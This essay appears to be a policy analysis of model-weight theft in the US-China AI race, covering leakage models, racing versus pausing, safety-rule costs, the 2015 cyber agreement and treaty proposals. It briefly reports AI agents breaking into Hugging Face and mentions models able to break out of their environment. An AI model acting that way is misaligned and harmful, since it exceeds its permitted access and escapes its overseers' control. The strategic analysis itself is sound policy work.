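where R is its own research, F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the fraction of the gap that leaks each month. R rises as the follower gets more computing power and better models. Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so roughly a tenth of the gap leaks each month. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from leakage. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

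That is twice its original lag, because leakage shrinks as the gap narrows. Solving the same equation with other leak rates shows how much room the leader loses.

| Share of the gap leaking each month | Time to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| None | About 20 months |
| 5.3% | About 15 months |
| 10.6% (Gan's figure) | 12 months |
| 21.3% | About 9 months |

A leader that expects more leakage has less time to slow down for safety work before a rival catches up. The exact number of months depends on Gan's assumptions, several of which come from an AI Futures Project scenario. Steady leakage also describes published papers, departing staff and distillation better than it describes weight theft. A thief can close nearly the whole gap as soon as it gets the stolen model running, so the leader's margin could be much shorter than in the table.

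### Does the prospect of copying discourage investment?

A company that expects its rivals to copy an invention will spend less on inventing, because it bears the whole cost and keeps only part of the gain. The rest goes to people who didn't pay for it, which economists call a spillover. Patents exist partly to deal with this problem, but patents and lawsuits are little use against a foreign intelligence service.

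Suppose a developer is g months ahead, and there is a probability p that a rival steals its model and has it running after d months. The developer's expected head start is

(1 − p)g + pd

With g = 8, d = 2 and p = 0.5, the expected head start is five months. Adding another month to g raises the expected head start by only 1 − p, or half a month. If each month ahead were worth $1 billion, the developer would pay at most $500 million for research that added a month to g. Without the threat of theft, it would pay up to $1 billion.

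Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how strong this effect could be at the extreme. Three labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing a risk of catastrophe that rises with speed. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much finishing earlier improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry has at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083.

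If every lab instead publishes its discoveries immediately, the threshold falls to r, or 0.0025. No lab can get ahead, and all of them work from one shared frontier, so each takes into account all the danger its research adds. The labs stretch a period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. The 18 months and 75% are inputs from the AI Futures Project, so these figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast.

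This is the best formal case that copying calms a race, but theft differs from Gan's ideal in important ways. Theft takes time, and even a short delay restores some of the reward for being first. In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and a two-month head start multiplies them by 1.16. A thief can also keep its own research secret and add it to what it stole, and Gan notes that private research restores the incentive to speed up. Gan also notes that the model leaves out foreign rivals, who are the most likely thieves.

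Francis (2026) brought the investment argument to the public in Palladium Magazine, arguing that Chinese distillation could destroy American labs' incentive to develop new models. Research and training can account for more than half of a major lab's compute costs. A company that runs a free copy avoids that expense and can charge customers less. Francis thinks the US government may have to pay for frontier training runs itself, because it will want the models for military reasons even if they no longer make money.

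However, spending has kept rising despite distillation, as Anthropic's compute commitments show. Francis concedes that the labs remain very well funded, with valuations approaching $1 trillion.

This is good evidence that copying has not stopped investment so far, but it doesn't show what the labs would have spent without copying. It also may not apply to theft, which can erase more of a lead than distillation can. But a thief with few chips could not serve most of a lab's customers, so the lab would keep much of its income.

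Expected theft might push a developer to spend more. If each model stays exclusive for only a few months, a developer stays ahead by finishing the next one sooner. A government that sees AI as essential to its defence may pay for this faster development whatever the commercial return. More spending could also attract more theft. In Commey's model of how adversaries acquire AI, they put more effort into getting a substitute when it is worth more to them.

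Theft could also change how much a follower invests in its own research. East German industry seems to have done less research of its own when it could rely on stolen work, and a state that can count on stealing models might do the same. But a stolen model that automates research would make the follower's own chips and engineers more productive, giving it a reason to invest more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft and cyberattacks make a large, lasting advantage harder to achieve and so lower the expected benefit of racing. This is plausible for a leader deciding whether to start racing, but less convincing for a follower that has just stolen a model it could not have built.

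### Would rivals be calmer if they could steal each other's models?

In an informal online exchange, Oliver Habryka, Trevor Levin and Ryan Greenblatt, who all write about AI risk, disagreed about whether better security makes a race safer. Habryka suspected that it might make things worse, because a country that can't steal its rival's best model doesn't know how good that model is. If it fears the worst, it may rush its own development even if the two countries are level. Habryka's best guess was that the safest arrangement would let major nations access each other's models, though he was not confident.

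He also thought that rivals who could catch up almost immediately would have less reason to rush, as in the investment argument, but he considered this less important than knowing how far along everyone is.

Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh support the claim about knowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can each advance at any speed up to 1, while the safe level of AI rises at a slower speed g. Each firm's new AI models stay hidden for a time L before release. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe speed is (1 − g)L ahead when the rival finds out. If g is 0.5 and AI models stay hidden for six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress.

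When the risk is moderate, both firms can keep to the safe speed only if L, the time models stay hidden, is below some limit. If the risk is low enough, they race whatever L is, and if it is high enough, they can hold back whatever L is. Spies who report on a rival's internal models effectively shorten L, so they could make restraint possible when the risk is moderate.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives a more mixed answer. In its model, a firm can stop development for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Shortening the delay eventually helps, but when the firms only partly trust each other, it can at first make things worse, because each would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first.

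In both of these models, a firm learns about its rival without acquiring the rival's technology. A spy could steal test results or training plans without taking the weights. Habryka agreed that access to a rival's model through an ordinary interface would provide much of the benefit, if a country could be sure it was testing the rival's best model. Another participant thought spying might provide enough of this knowledge by default.

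Secret theft also informs only the thief, who finds out how good the victim's model is. The victim learns nothing about the thief and may not know that the theft happened. Habryka's argument works only if both countries can steal from each other and both know it. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if espionage can't keep a rival informed and roughly level, a superintelligence project may provoke military intervention.

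### Levin's example

Levin answered Habryka with an example in which a company or country, X, has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. With its current chips, X could use it to train a much better model in four months, then use that model to train a roughly superintelligent one in another four. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the compute, so each step would take Y 20 months.

Neither side knows these figures exactly. X is 80% confident that each of Y's steps would take between 5 and 80 months. If Y can't steal the current model, it will need about 18 months (range 12 to 24) to build something similar.

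Levin concludes that X can be confident of having 17 months (12 + 5) if there is no theft, but only five if there is one. With 17 months, X could use more than half of its compute for safety and still have time to negotiate with Y, but with only five it would feel it had to race.

The arithmetic has a slip. The five months is the low end for one of Y's training steps, and Y needs two.

| Time until Y has superintelligence | Without theft | With theft |
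|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 58 months (18 + 20 + 20) | 40 months (20 + 20) |
| Levin's cautious estimate | 17 months (12 + 5) | 5 months |
| Cautious estimate with both steps | 22 months (12 + 5 + 5) | 10 months (5 + 5) |

The correction does not change the main point, since security still gives X 12 months on the cautious estimates. But it affects how desperate X should be. X needs about eight months at full speed. On Levin's figure, X could not be sure of finishing before Y, but on the corrected figure it would have two months to spare.

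Even the corrected figure may be too pessimistic. If training turns out to be unexpectedly easy for Y, it will probably be easy for X too, and X has five times the compute. Y could win only if X slowed down a lot, or if Y had more chips or better methods than X realised. On the central estimates, X could take five times as long as it needed and still finish at the same time as Y.

In Levin's example, then, X wants to race partly because it doesn't know enough about Y, which is close to Habryka's original point. But X most needs to know how many chips Y has, and it doesn't learn that by letting Y steal the model.

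The example also assumes that Y steals only once. If Y also stole X's second model when X completed it in month four, Y would have only one 20-month step left and would finish in month 24 instead of month 40. X would then have much less time to spare for safety.

### Greenblatt and late security

Greenblatt thought the timing of security mattered more than the choice between security and no security. In his scenario, a lab builds a model for commercial reasons, and the model makes AI research perhaps ten times as fast. The lab's security is weak, and China steals the model at once. The US government locks down the lab only after the theft. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research has already sped up a great deal, so the United States races to build something much smarter than humans.

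This order of events loses the advantages of both early security and lasting openness. The thief already has a model that speeds up its research, so the victim has lost much of its lead. After the lockdown, the thief can no longer see how far the victim has progressed. Since the next advantage will be harder to steal, both have more reason to pursue it. Greenblatt thinks that preparing extreme security earlier would give the United States a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and probably more time before AI far surpasses humans.

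*The IAEA Solution* gives the point about negotiation some formal support. In its model, rivals can sometimes avoid a race if the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A laggard that can steal those discoveries has less reason to agree.

One objection is that a lab without good security would have to pause to build it, and that this pause might be useful in itself. Greenblatt doubted that the lab would pause, especially if AI was advancing quickly. He also thought the pause would come too early, because a pause is more useful once a lab has very powerful AI to help with safety work.

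Habryka objected for a different reason. He expected labs to remain vulnerable to the most capable states whatever anyone did, since keeping such attackers out would be unprecedented. The security forecast behind AI 2027 offers some support for this. It estimates that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year, which is longer than the eight months X needs for both training steps in Levin's example. An emergency lockdown might not be finished before the race was over, and the thief could steal again in the meantime.

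That makes Greenblatt's neat sequence less likely, but it strengthens his case for starting early. It also weakens Habryka's hope for a stable balance, which depends on both sides expecting their access to last. A government that had just lost a model would be trying hard to end that access.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Habryka compared knowing about a rival's models to knowing how many nuclear weapons it has. Suppose two countries are equally strong, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each will build more weapons to be safe, see the other doing the same, and build more again. If each could count the other's weapons, they might stop building more.

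Levin pointed out that a country that steals a rival's model gains the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give it any. Having more warheads also does little to help a country make them faster, and once it has several thousand, extra ones add very little. But a model that automates AI research helps to build its successor. If a country steals a powerful model and doesn't use it to build a better one, its rival may do so.

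Habryka agreed that automated research was an important argument against letting models spread. But he thought compute would matter more than weights, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. That fits the earlier estimates, in which a thief with a fifth of the leader's compute progresses at between a fifth and a half of the leader's pace. This is somewhat reassuring for the leader, but the theft still speeds up the thief's research.

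The historical record supports Habryka's side less than one might expect. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as an example of ignorance driving a build-up. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviets had four, compared with its own 40. But by Emery-Xu and colleagues' figures, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning the truth.

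Their account of Sputnik supports the same conclusion. Before the Soviet launch in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. Clear evidence that a rival was slightly ahead made him speed it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

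These three selected cases can't settle how governments would react to news about AI, but they suggest that accurate information often fails to calm a race, particularly when it shows that the rivals are close. A theft makes that failure more likely, because the thief learns where the victim stands and gets closer at the same time. Reliable information about a rival's chips and test results would provide most of what Habryka wants without giving a second country a model that can do AI research.

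## Does the risk of theft weaken the case for racing or the case for pausing?

The risk of theft weakens both cases, but it weakens the case for racing more. A developer that races with poor security may be building each new model for its rival too. A developer that slows down alone relies on its lead, and a theft could erase most of it. Theft matters much less for a pause that the rival joins, or for a short one that the developer uses to improve its security.

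### Racing to stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essays, Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to decide military competition between states, and he wants the United States to build it well before China does. His reason is partly safety. He argues that a lead of one to two years would let the United States spend perhaps an extra six months making sure the AI was safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time for this.

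Aschenbrenner thinks racing makes sense only if the labs adopt strict security, since China could otherwise copy whatever they built. He worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, which he thinks would wipe out any American lead. He accepts that strict security would slow the labs. A 10% slowdown might hurt a lab that accepted it alone, but if every American lab did, the country would keep 90% of its pace and stop letting China copy the results.

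In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years. He thought labs that kept their secrets would be years ahead. The measured American lead is now three to ten months. This fits his warning, but published research and distillation could explain the short lead just as well.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) bases a similar case on compute. It argues that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls, stopped distillation and promoted exports of American AI. If Washington does nothing, Anthropic expects Chinese labs to be only a few months behind. It warns that such a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on AI safety if the United States were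 far ahead.

Anthropic's recommendations leave out the security of weights, which is a serious gap. If the United States built a lead of 12 to 24 months, a theft that put China two months behind would erase 10 to 22 months of it. Success in restricting China's access to chips and distillation would therefore make theft more rewarding. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly filled this gap by proposing that companies developing advanced models be required to protect their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

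### Racing on the rival's behalf

Suppose the leader needs 24 months at full speed to build superintelligence. Its rival is eight months behind and works half as fast, so it would need 64 months on its own. If the rival instead steals every new model and gets it running after two months, it will have superintelligence in 26 months, more than three years sooner, because it now advances at the leader's speed.

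Ryan Greenblatt expects something like this if AI advances quickly. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he predicts security of about SL3 or worse when models first make AI research labour ten times as fast, and at most SL4 when models outperform the best human experts. He thinks a determined state could easily steal the earlier models and would probably steal the later ones. He expects defences to hold only once AI is far beyond human ability, partly because AI would help build them. He also thinks the United States would steal China's models if China were ahead and kept them closed.

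Rivals would then be roughly equal, except in how much compute they had and how quickly and well they put the models to use. These are one researcher's guesses, but the first stage may already have arrived. Cotra estimates that researchers at Anthropic now work around ten times faster, and the more careful labs are aiming for about SL3.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would defeat its own purpose. States race because they believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain decisive military power. A rival that believes this has a strong reason to stop the leader, by force if necessary. Racing would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and victory could concentrate enough power to undermine liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other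 to do the same.

Security does not resolve this dilemma for the leader. Leaks from its labs would erase the lead it was racing for, but preventing them would give its rival more reason to fear sudden defeat and to consider an attack.

### Would compute or faster deployment keep the leader ahead?

A supporter of racing can reply that a thief with few chips will still fall behind. The table uses the same example to estimate how long the leader could stop work and still build superintelligence first, depending on how fast its rival works.

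| Rival's pace compared with the leader's | Time to spare without theft | Time to spare after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 months | 2 months |
| Three-quarters | About 19 months | 10 months |
| Half | 40 months | 26 months |

A leader whose rival is short of chips therefore has plenty of spare time even after a theft. But if the leader uses none of that time and the rival keeps stealing, the leader finishes only two months ahead, however few chips the rival has. Even a leader that finishes first may fall behind along the way. If it stopped for 26 months, the rival would match its model after two months and have a better one soon afterwards, which it could use for hacking or weapons research.

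Aschenbrenner rejects the reply about compute because he thinks China may be able to build enormous data centres more easily than the United States and may take fewer precautions. The first point looks weaker than it did in 2024, since Huawei is on course to produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. The second point is harder to dismiss, because a rival that skips safety work could move faster than its share of the world's chips would suggest.

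Faster deployment is a less reliable advantage. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that China is most likely to win on deployment. He says China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and plans to use them sooner in factories, robots and drones. Anthropic also warns that faster adoption could make up for weaker models. A theft would give China the better models as well.

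Chips would still limit how many copies China could run, so Greenblatt concludes that export controls must cover the chips that run models as well as the ones that train them.

### Slowing down alone requires a lead that lasts

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) considers what safety-minded labs should do if they can't get a global pause, which he would prefer. ("SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the policy he opposes.) He suggests that they keep going until they are close to superintelligence, then stop together and spend their joint lead over less careful developers on safety research, with help from their very advanced models. They would release a superintelligence just before anyone overtook them, so a six-month lead would give them six months of research. He calls this strategy "burning the lead".

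If labs plan to use their lead to pause for safety work, a theft would do the most harm to that plan just as the pause began. The labs would then hold the most capable models ever built, and a thief who took one could keep developing it while they did the safety work. These labs therefore need strong security before they pause.

Suppose the leading lab is eight months ahead of its rival, and there is a 40% chance of a theft that cuts its lead to two months. Its expected lead is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2, or 5.6 months. But the real lead will be either eight months or two, so a five-month pause has a 40% chance of putting the lab behind. If there is no theft, the lab restarts three months ahead. If there is one, its rival overtakes it after two months and is three months ahead by the time the lab restarts.

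If losing the lead would be a disaster, the planner should ask how long the lab can pause while keeping the risk of losing it acceptably low. The table assumes the planner accepts a 10% risk and the rival matches the leader's normal pace.

| Chance of theft | Expected lead | Longest acceptable pause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.6 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 6.8 months | 2 months |
| 10% | 7.4 months | 8 months |
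| 5% | 7.7 months | 8 months |

Cutting the chance of theft from 40% to 20% raises the expected lead but doesn't allow a longer pause. Cutting it to 10% allows a pause of the full eight months. A half-finished security programme may therefore do little for a lab that wants to slow down, even if it is worth having for other reasons.

The lab could pause for longer if it knew it would notice a theft at once, because it could then resume work early. But it can't count on noticing quickly. The SolarWinds intrusion went undetected for about nine months, which is longer than the lab's whole lead in this example.

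The lead may also be much smaller than eight months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to burn. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks burning the lead amounts in practice to racing, since labs must first go as fast as they can to build the lead. The risk of theft strengthens his objection, because the extra speed certainly brings dangerous AI closer, while the pause meant to justify it depends on nobody stealing the model.

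### How a pause could reduce the risk

A pause also has some advantages against thieves. While a lab isn't producing better models, a thief who already has its newest one gains nothing by breaking in again. That model loses value as free models catch up. The lab could use the time to improve its security, although its best model would remain a target.

Greenblatt doubted that a lab would stop for this reason while AI was advancing quickly, but Anthropic has since done so to some extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. OpenAI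 also paused training in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Six weeks is short compared with the year that the forecast behind AI 2027 allows for getting from security level SL3 to SL5. Anthropic could fix some weaknesses in that time, but it probably couldn't make itself secure against a top-priority Chinese operation.

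The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a unilateral pause that would put less of the lead at risk. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he suggests that a lab stop frontier training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody else pauses. But a state could slow its public labs while a secret project worked on a stolen model, and the paused lab might mistake this for cooperation.

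If both sides keep to a pause, neither needs a lead. A thief that stole a model before the pause could still misuse it, and would have a better starting point if it later cheated. But the theft would not put the thief ahead as long as both sides kept to the agreement and could check that the other was doing so.

### How much lead do safety rules cost?

Many opponents of AI regulation say that safety rules would let China catch up. In November 2025, Alexander estimated how much such rules would cost AI companies, based on three proposed or enacted American laws that mainly require them to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He guessed that the testing would cost about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would add more, so he put the total at 1% of training costs.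 He allowed another 1% for later requirements, such as outside audits and devices that track where chips are.

He estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute. By his figures, safety rules would reduce a tenfold advantage in training run size to about 9.8-fold. He thinks a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 2% loss would shorten the lead by three to six days, and even a 10% loss would shorten it by only two to five weeks.

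The theft in the earlier example shortens the lead by six months, about 30 to 60 times as much as the 2% loss does. Safety rules could therefore lengthen the lead on balance if they made theft even slightly less likely. Alexander points out that California's SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased weights. A reporting requirement doesn't ensure good protection, so it may reduce the risk of theft only slightly, but it also causes little delay.

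His estimate doesn't apply to a pause or a deliberate slowdown, which would cause much more delay. It is still a good answer to people who oppose safety testing because of China but support selling China advanced chips. According to the figures he cites, those sales could cut the American advantage in new compute from between tenfold and thirtyfold to about twofold.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

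In July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for AI companies to slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. His plan has three steps:

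1. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access to each lab as its employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

He thought that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. These claims are hard to reconcile unless China also slows down. In November, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two would use up more than the whole lead. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 might be enough, but only if nobody stole a model in the meantime.

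His November essay rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones. His answer to worries about China, as summarised in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow it. He backs three bills to slow China down, all aimed at chips and the machines that make them. His plan for keeping the lead relies mainly on chips, as does the one in the paper on 2028.

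Many of Amodei's critics doubt his motives or his view of China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it called for a slowdown. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals in Washington.

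The AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Theft strengthens Lifland's argument by shortening a lead that is already too short, though the argument doesn't depend on theft.

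Lifland also estimates how much the measures in the November essay would delay advanced AI. The table compares his figures with the time lost to Alexander's safety rules and to a theft.

| Measure or event | Time lost by the leader |
|---|---|
| A six-week delay to one model's pretraining | 2–3 days |
| Alexander's safety rules | 3–6 days |
| A 14-day waiting period for every new model | 2–4 weeks |
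| A 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | 2–5 months |
| One theft that cuts an eight-month lead to two | 6 months |

The six-week delay sets the lab back so little because its other research continues. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the setback. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

If only American labs observed the longer waiting period, they could probably do so without losing their lead if it were eight months, but not if a theft had cut it to two. A thief would also have no reason to wait. If it stole a new model as soon as the developer finished it and had it running two months later, it could start using the model for AI research at about the same time as the developer, or up to a month earlier.

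## Can international agreements limit theft or require secure weights?

Governments could reduce the risk of theft by promising not to steal, or by promising to make their own labs protect model weights. China and the United States made the first promise in 2015. Chinese hacking of companies was falling at the time, though probably not mainly because of the promise. A duty to secure weights looks more useful for frontier AI, but few draft agreements contain one and compliance would be hard to check.

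### The 2015 promise

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, while the Obama administration was threatening sanctions over Chinese hacking. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to cooperate on investigations, hold high-level talks on cybercrime twice a year and set up a hotline. The deal included no inspections or penalties.

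The 2015 US-China cyber agreement did not cover ordinary spying. The Obama administration (2015) said that it did not hack for commercial gain, but it never offered to stop hacking for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, China seemed to be accepting the American distinction between these two kinds of hacking for the first time.

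In November, the G20 (2015), whose members include China and Russia, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage* quotes Obama saying that the United States drafted the text. The G20 statement gave the norm more supporters, but its "should" is weaker than the "will" in the deal with China.

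### Did the promise reduce theft?

The main evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye studied 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it thought were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. These monthly figures seem to include every break-in still active that month, so a long one would be counted in more than one month.

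Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise on economic cyber-espionage. But this spying began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before China made the promise, and several other explanations for the decline are possible.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem |
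|---|---|---|
| The promise | Break-ins dropped further just before Xi's visit | Most of the two-year fall may have happened anyway |
| American pressure | The US charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the fall began | FireEye could not see why Beijing changed course |
| Chinese reforms | Xi centralised military hacking and cracked down on private use of state resources | The main military reorganisation came at the end of 2015 |
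| Public exposure | FireEye and others described Chinese operations in detail from 2013 | One exposed group replaced its tools and carried on |
| Undercounting | Victims may find break-ins months or years later | This is unlikely to explain a fall of about 90% |

FireEye credits the decline to a combination of reforms, exposure and American pressure, and calls the agreement only "one point" among these changes. Its executive Kevin Mandia also credited the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. The blog emptywheel complained that FireEye didn't provide a breakdown by country. One might have helped to separate these causes, since American pressure should have reduced attacks on American companies most.

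The timing suggests that American pressure mattered more than the wording of the promise. The promise may still have helped by giving Beijing a respectable way to avoid sanctions.

The agreement did not last. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still supporting the hacking of American companies to obtain trade secrets. In November, the senior NSA official Rob Joyce said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month, US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from more than 45 technology companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security. Washington had a reason to publicise these accusations during a trade war, but the charges described particular hackers and intrusions.

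Even a large fall in hacking might not protect weights very well. FireEye described the remaining Chinese threat in 2016 as "less voluminous but more focused". Suppose ten groups try to steal a model in a year, nine with a 5% chance of success and one with a 50% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 68%. An agreement that stops the nine weaker groups cuts attempts by 90%, but it cuts the chance of a theft only to 50%.

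### Does the promise cover frontier models?

The 2015 promise depends on how a government steals something and what it wants it for.

| Theft | Does the promise forbid it? |
|---|---|
| State hackers take weights to give to a Chinese AI company | Yes |
| A military hacking unit takes them for its own use | No |
| A spy agency bribes an employee to carry them out on a disk | Probably not, because the theft isn't "cyber-enabled" |
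| A military unit takes them and a company gets a copy a year later | It depends on what the unit intended, which is very hard to prove |

A frontier model is a commercial product, but it can also find software flaws that an intelligence service would want to exploit. FireEye had a similar problem with stolen navigation technology. An army or a company could use the technology equally well, so FireEye could not classify such thefts without knowing what the thief did with the data.

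American officials would struggle to argue that frontier models are purely commercial, because Washington restricts the chips used to build them and seeks early access to the models. Lohn recalls hoping after the 2015 meeting that China would limit its hacking to targets that Americans considered legitimate. He now hears less optimism about restraint, and says China seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire technology, alongside buying data and recruiting experts. A ban on hacking alone could lead China to use the other methods more.

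The two governments could agree not to steal the weights of any model above some level of capability, whatever the purpose. But each would give up a valuable source of intelligence, and neither could be sure that the other had stopped.

A promise not to pass on stolen weights might be more realistic than a promise not to steal them. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that already have nuclear weapons similarly undertake "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" the weapons or control over them. An intelligence service could keep such a promise while continuing to spy, and it would often want to keep the weights to itself anyway to preserve its advantage. The promise would do little to protect the developer's lead, but it could help keep the model away from criminals.

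### Why a limit on training needs secure weights

The most detailed proposal for halting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility.

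These rules would make it hard to train a powerful new model in secret, but not to run a stolen one. The two-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 1,000 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a thief could run a copy on them without having to declare them. The thief could also fine-tune it without approval using up to 10²² operations, which the same chips could perform in about a week.

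Scher and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They want governments to stop AI development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, and accept that a later agreement would need more invasive controls on inference. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above their proposed limit and had published the weights of many of them.

An agreement signed now would also have to deal with models that already speed up AI research. Their owners could promise to delete them, but rivals could not confirm that no copies remained. The halt would therefore require keeping the weights secure.

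Theft could also bring new countries into the race. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next-closest country would catch up in a couple of years. If that country stole a model and had it running after two months, it would catch up about 22 months sooner.

Stolen methods would also weaken the limit. According to a study the MIRI team cites, the transformer architecture cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. With a secret improvement of that size, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would previously have needed about seven times as much computing.

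### What the proposals require

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Terms that bear on security | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Governments and developers | Logged, supervised access to training data; protection against copying | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body |
| The related draft for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Governments and developers | Similar, with stricter secrecy for the inspecting agency | One international agency |
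| The Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Developers above a compute threshold | Audits of information security | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| A Narrow Path | Developers of powerful models | A ban on models that can break out of their environment | National regulators, under a treaty |

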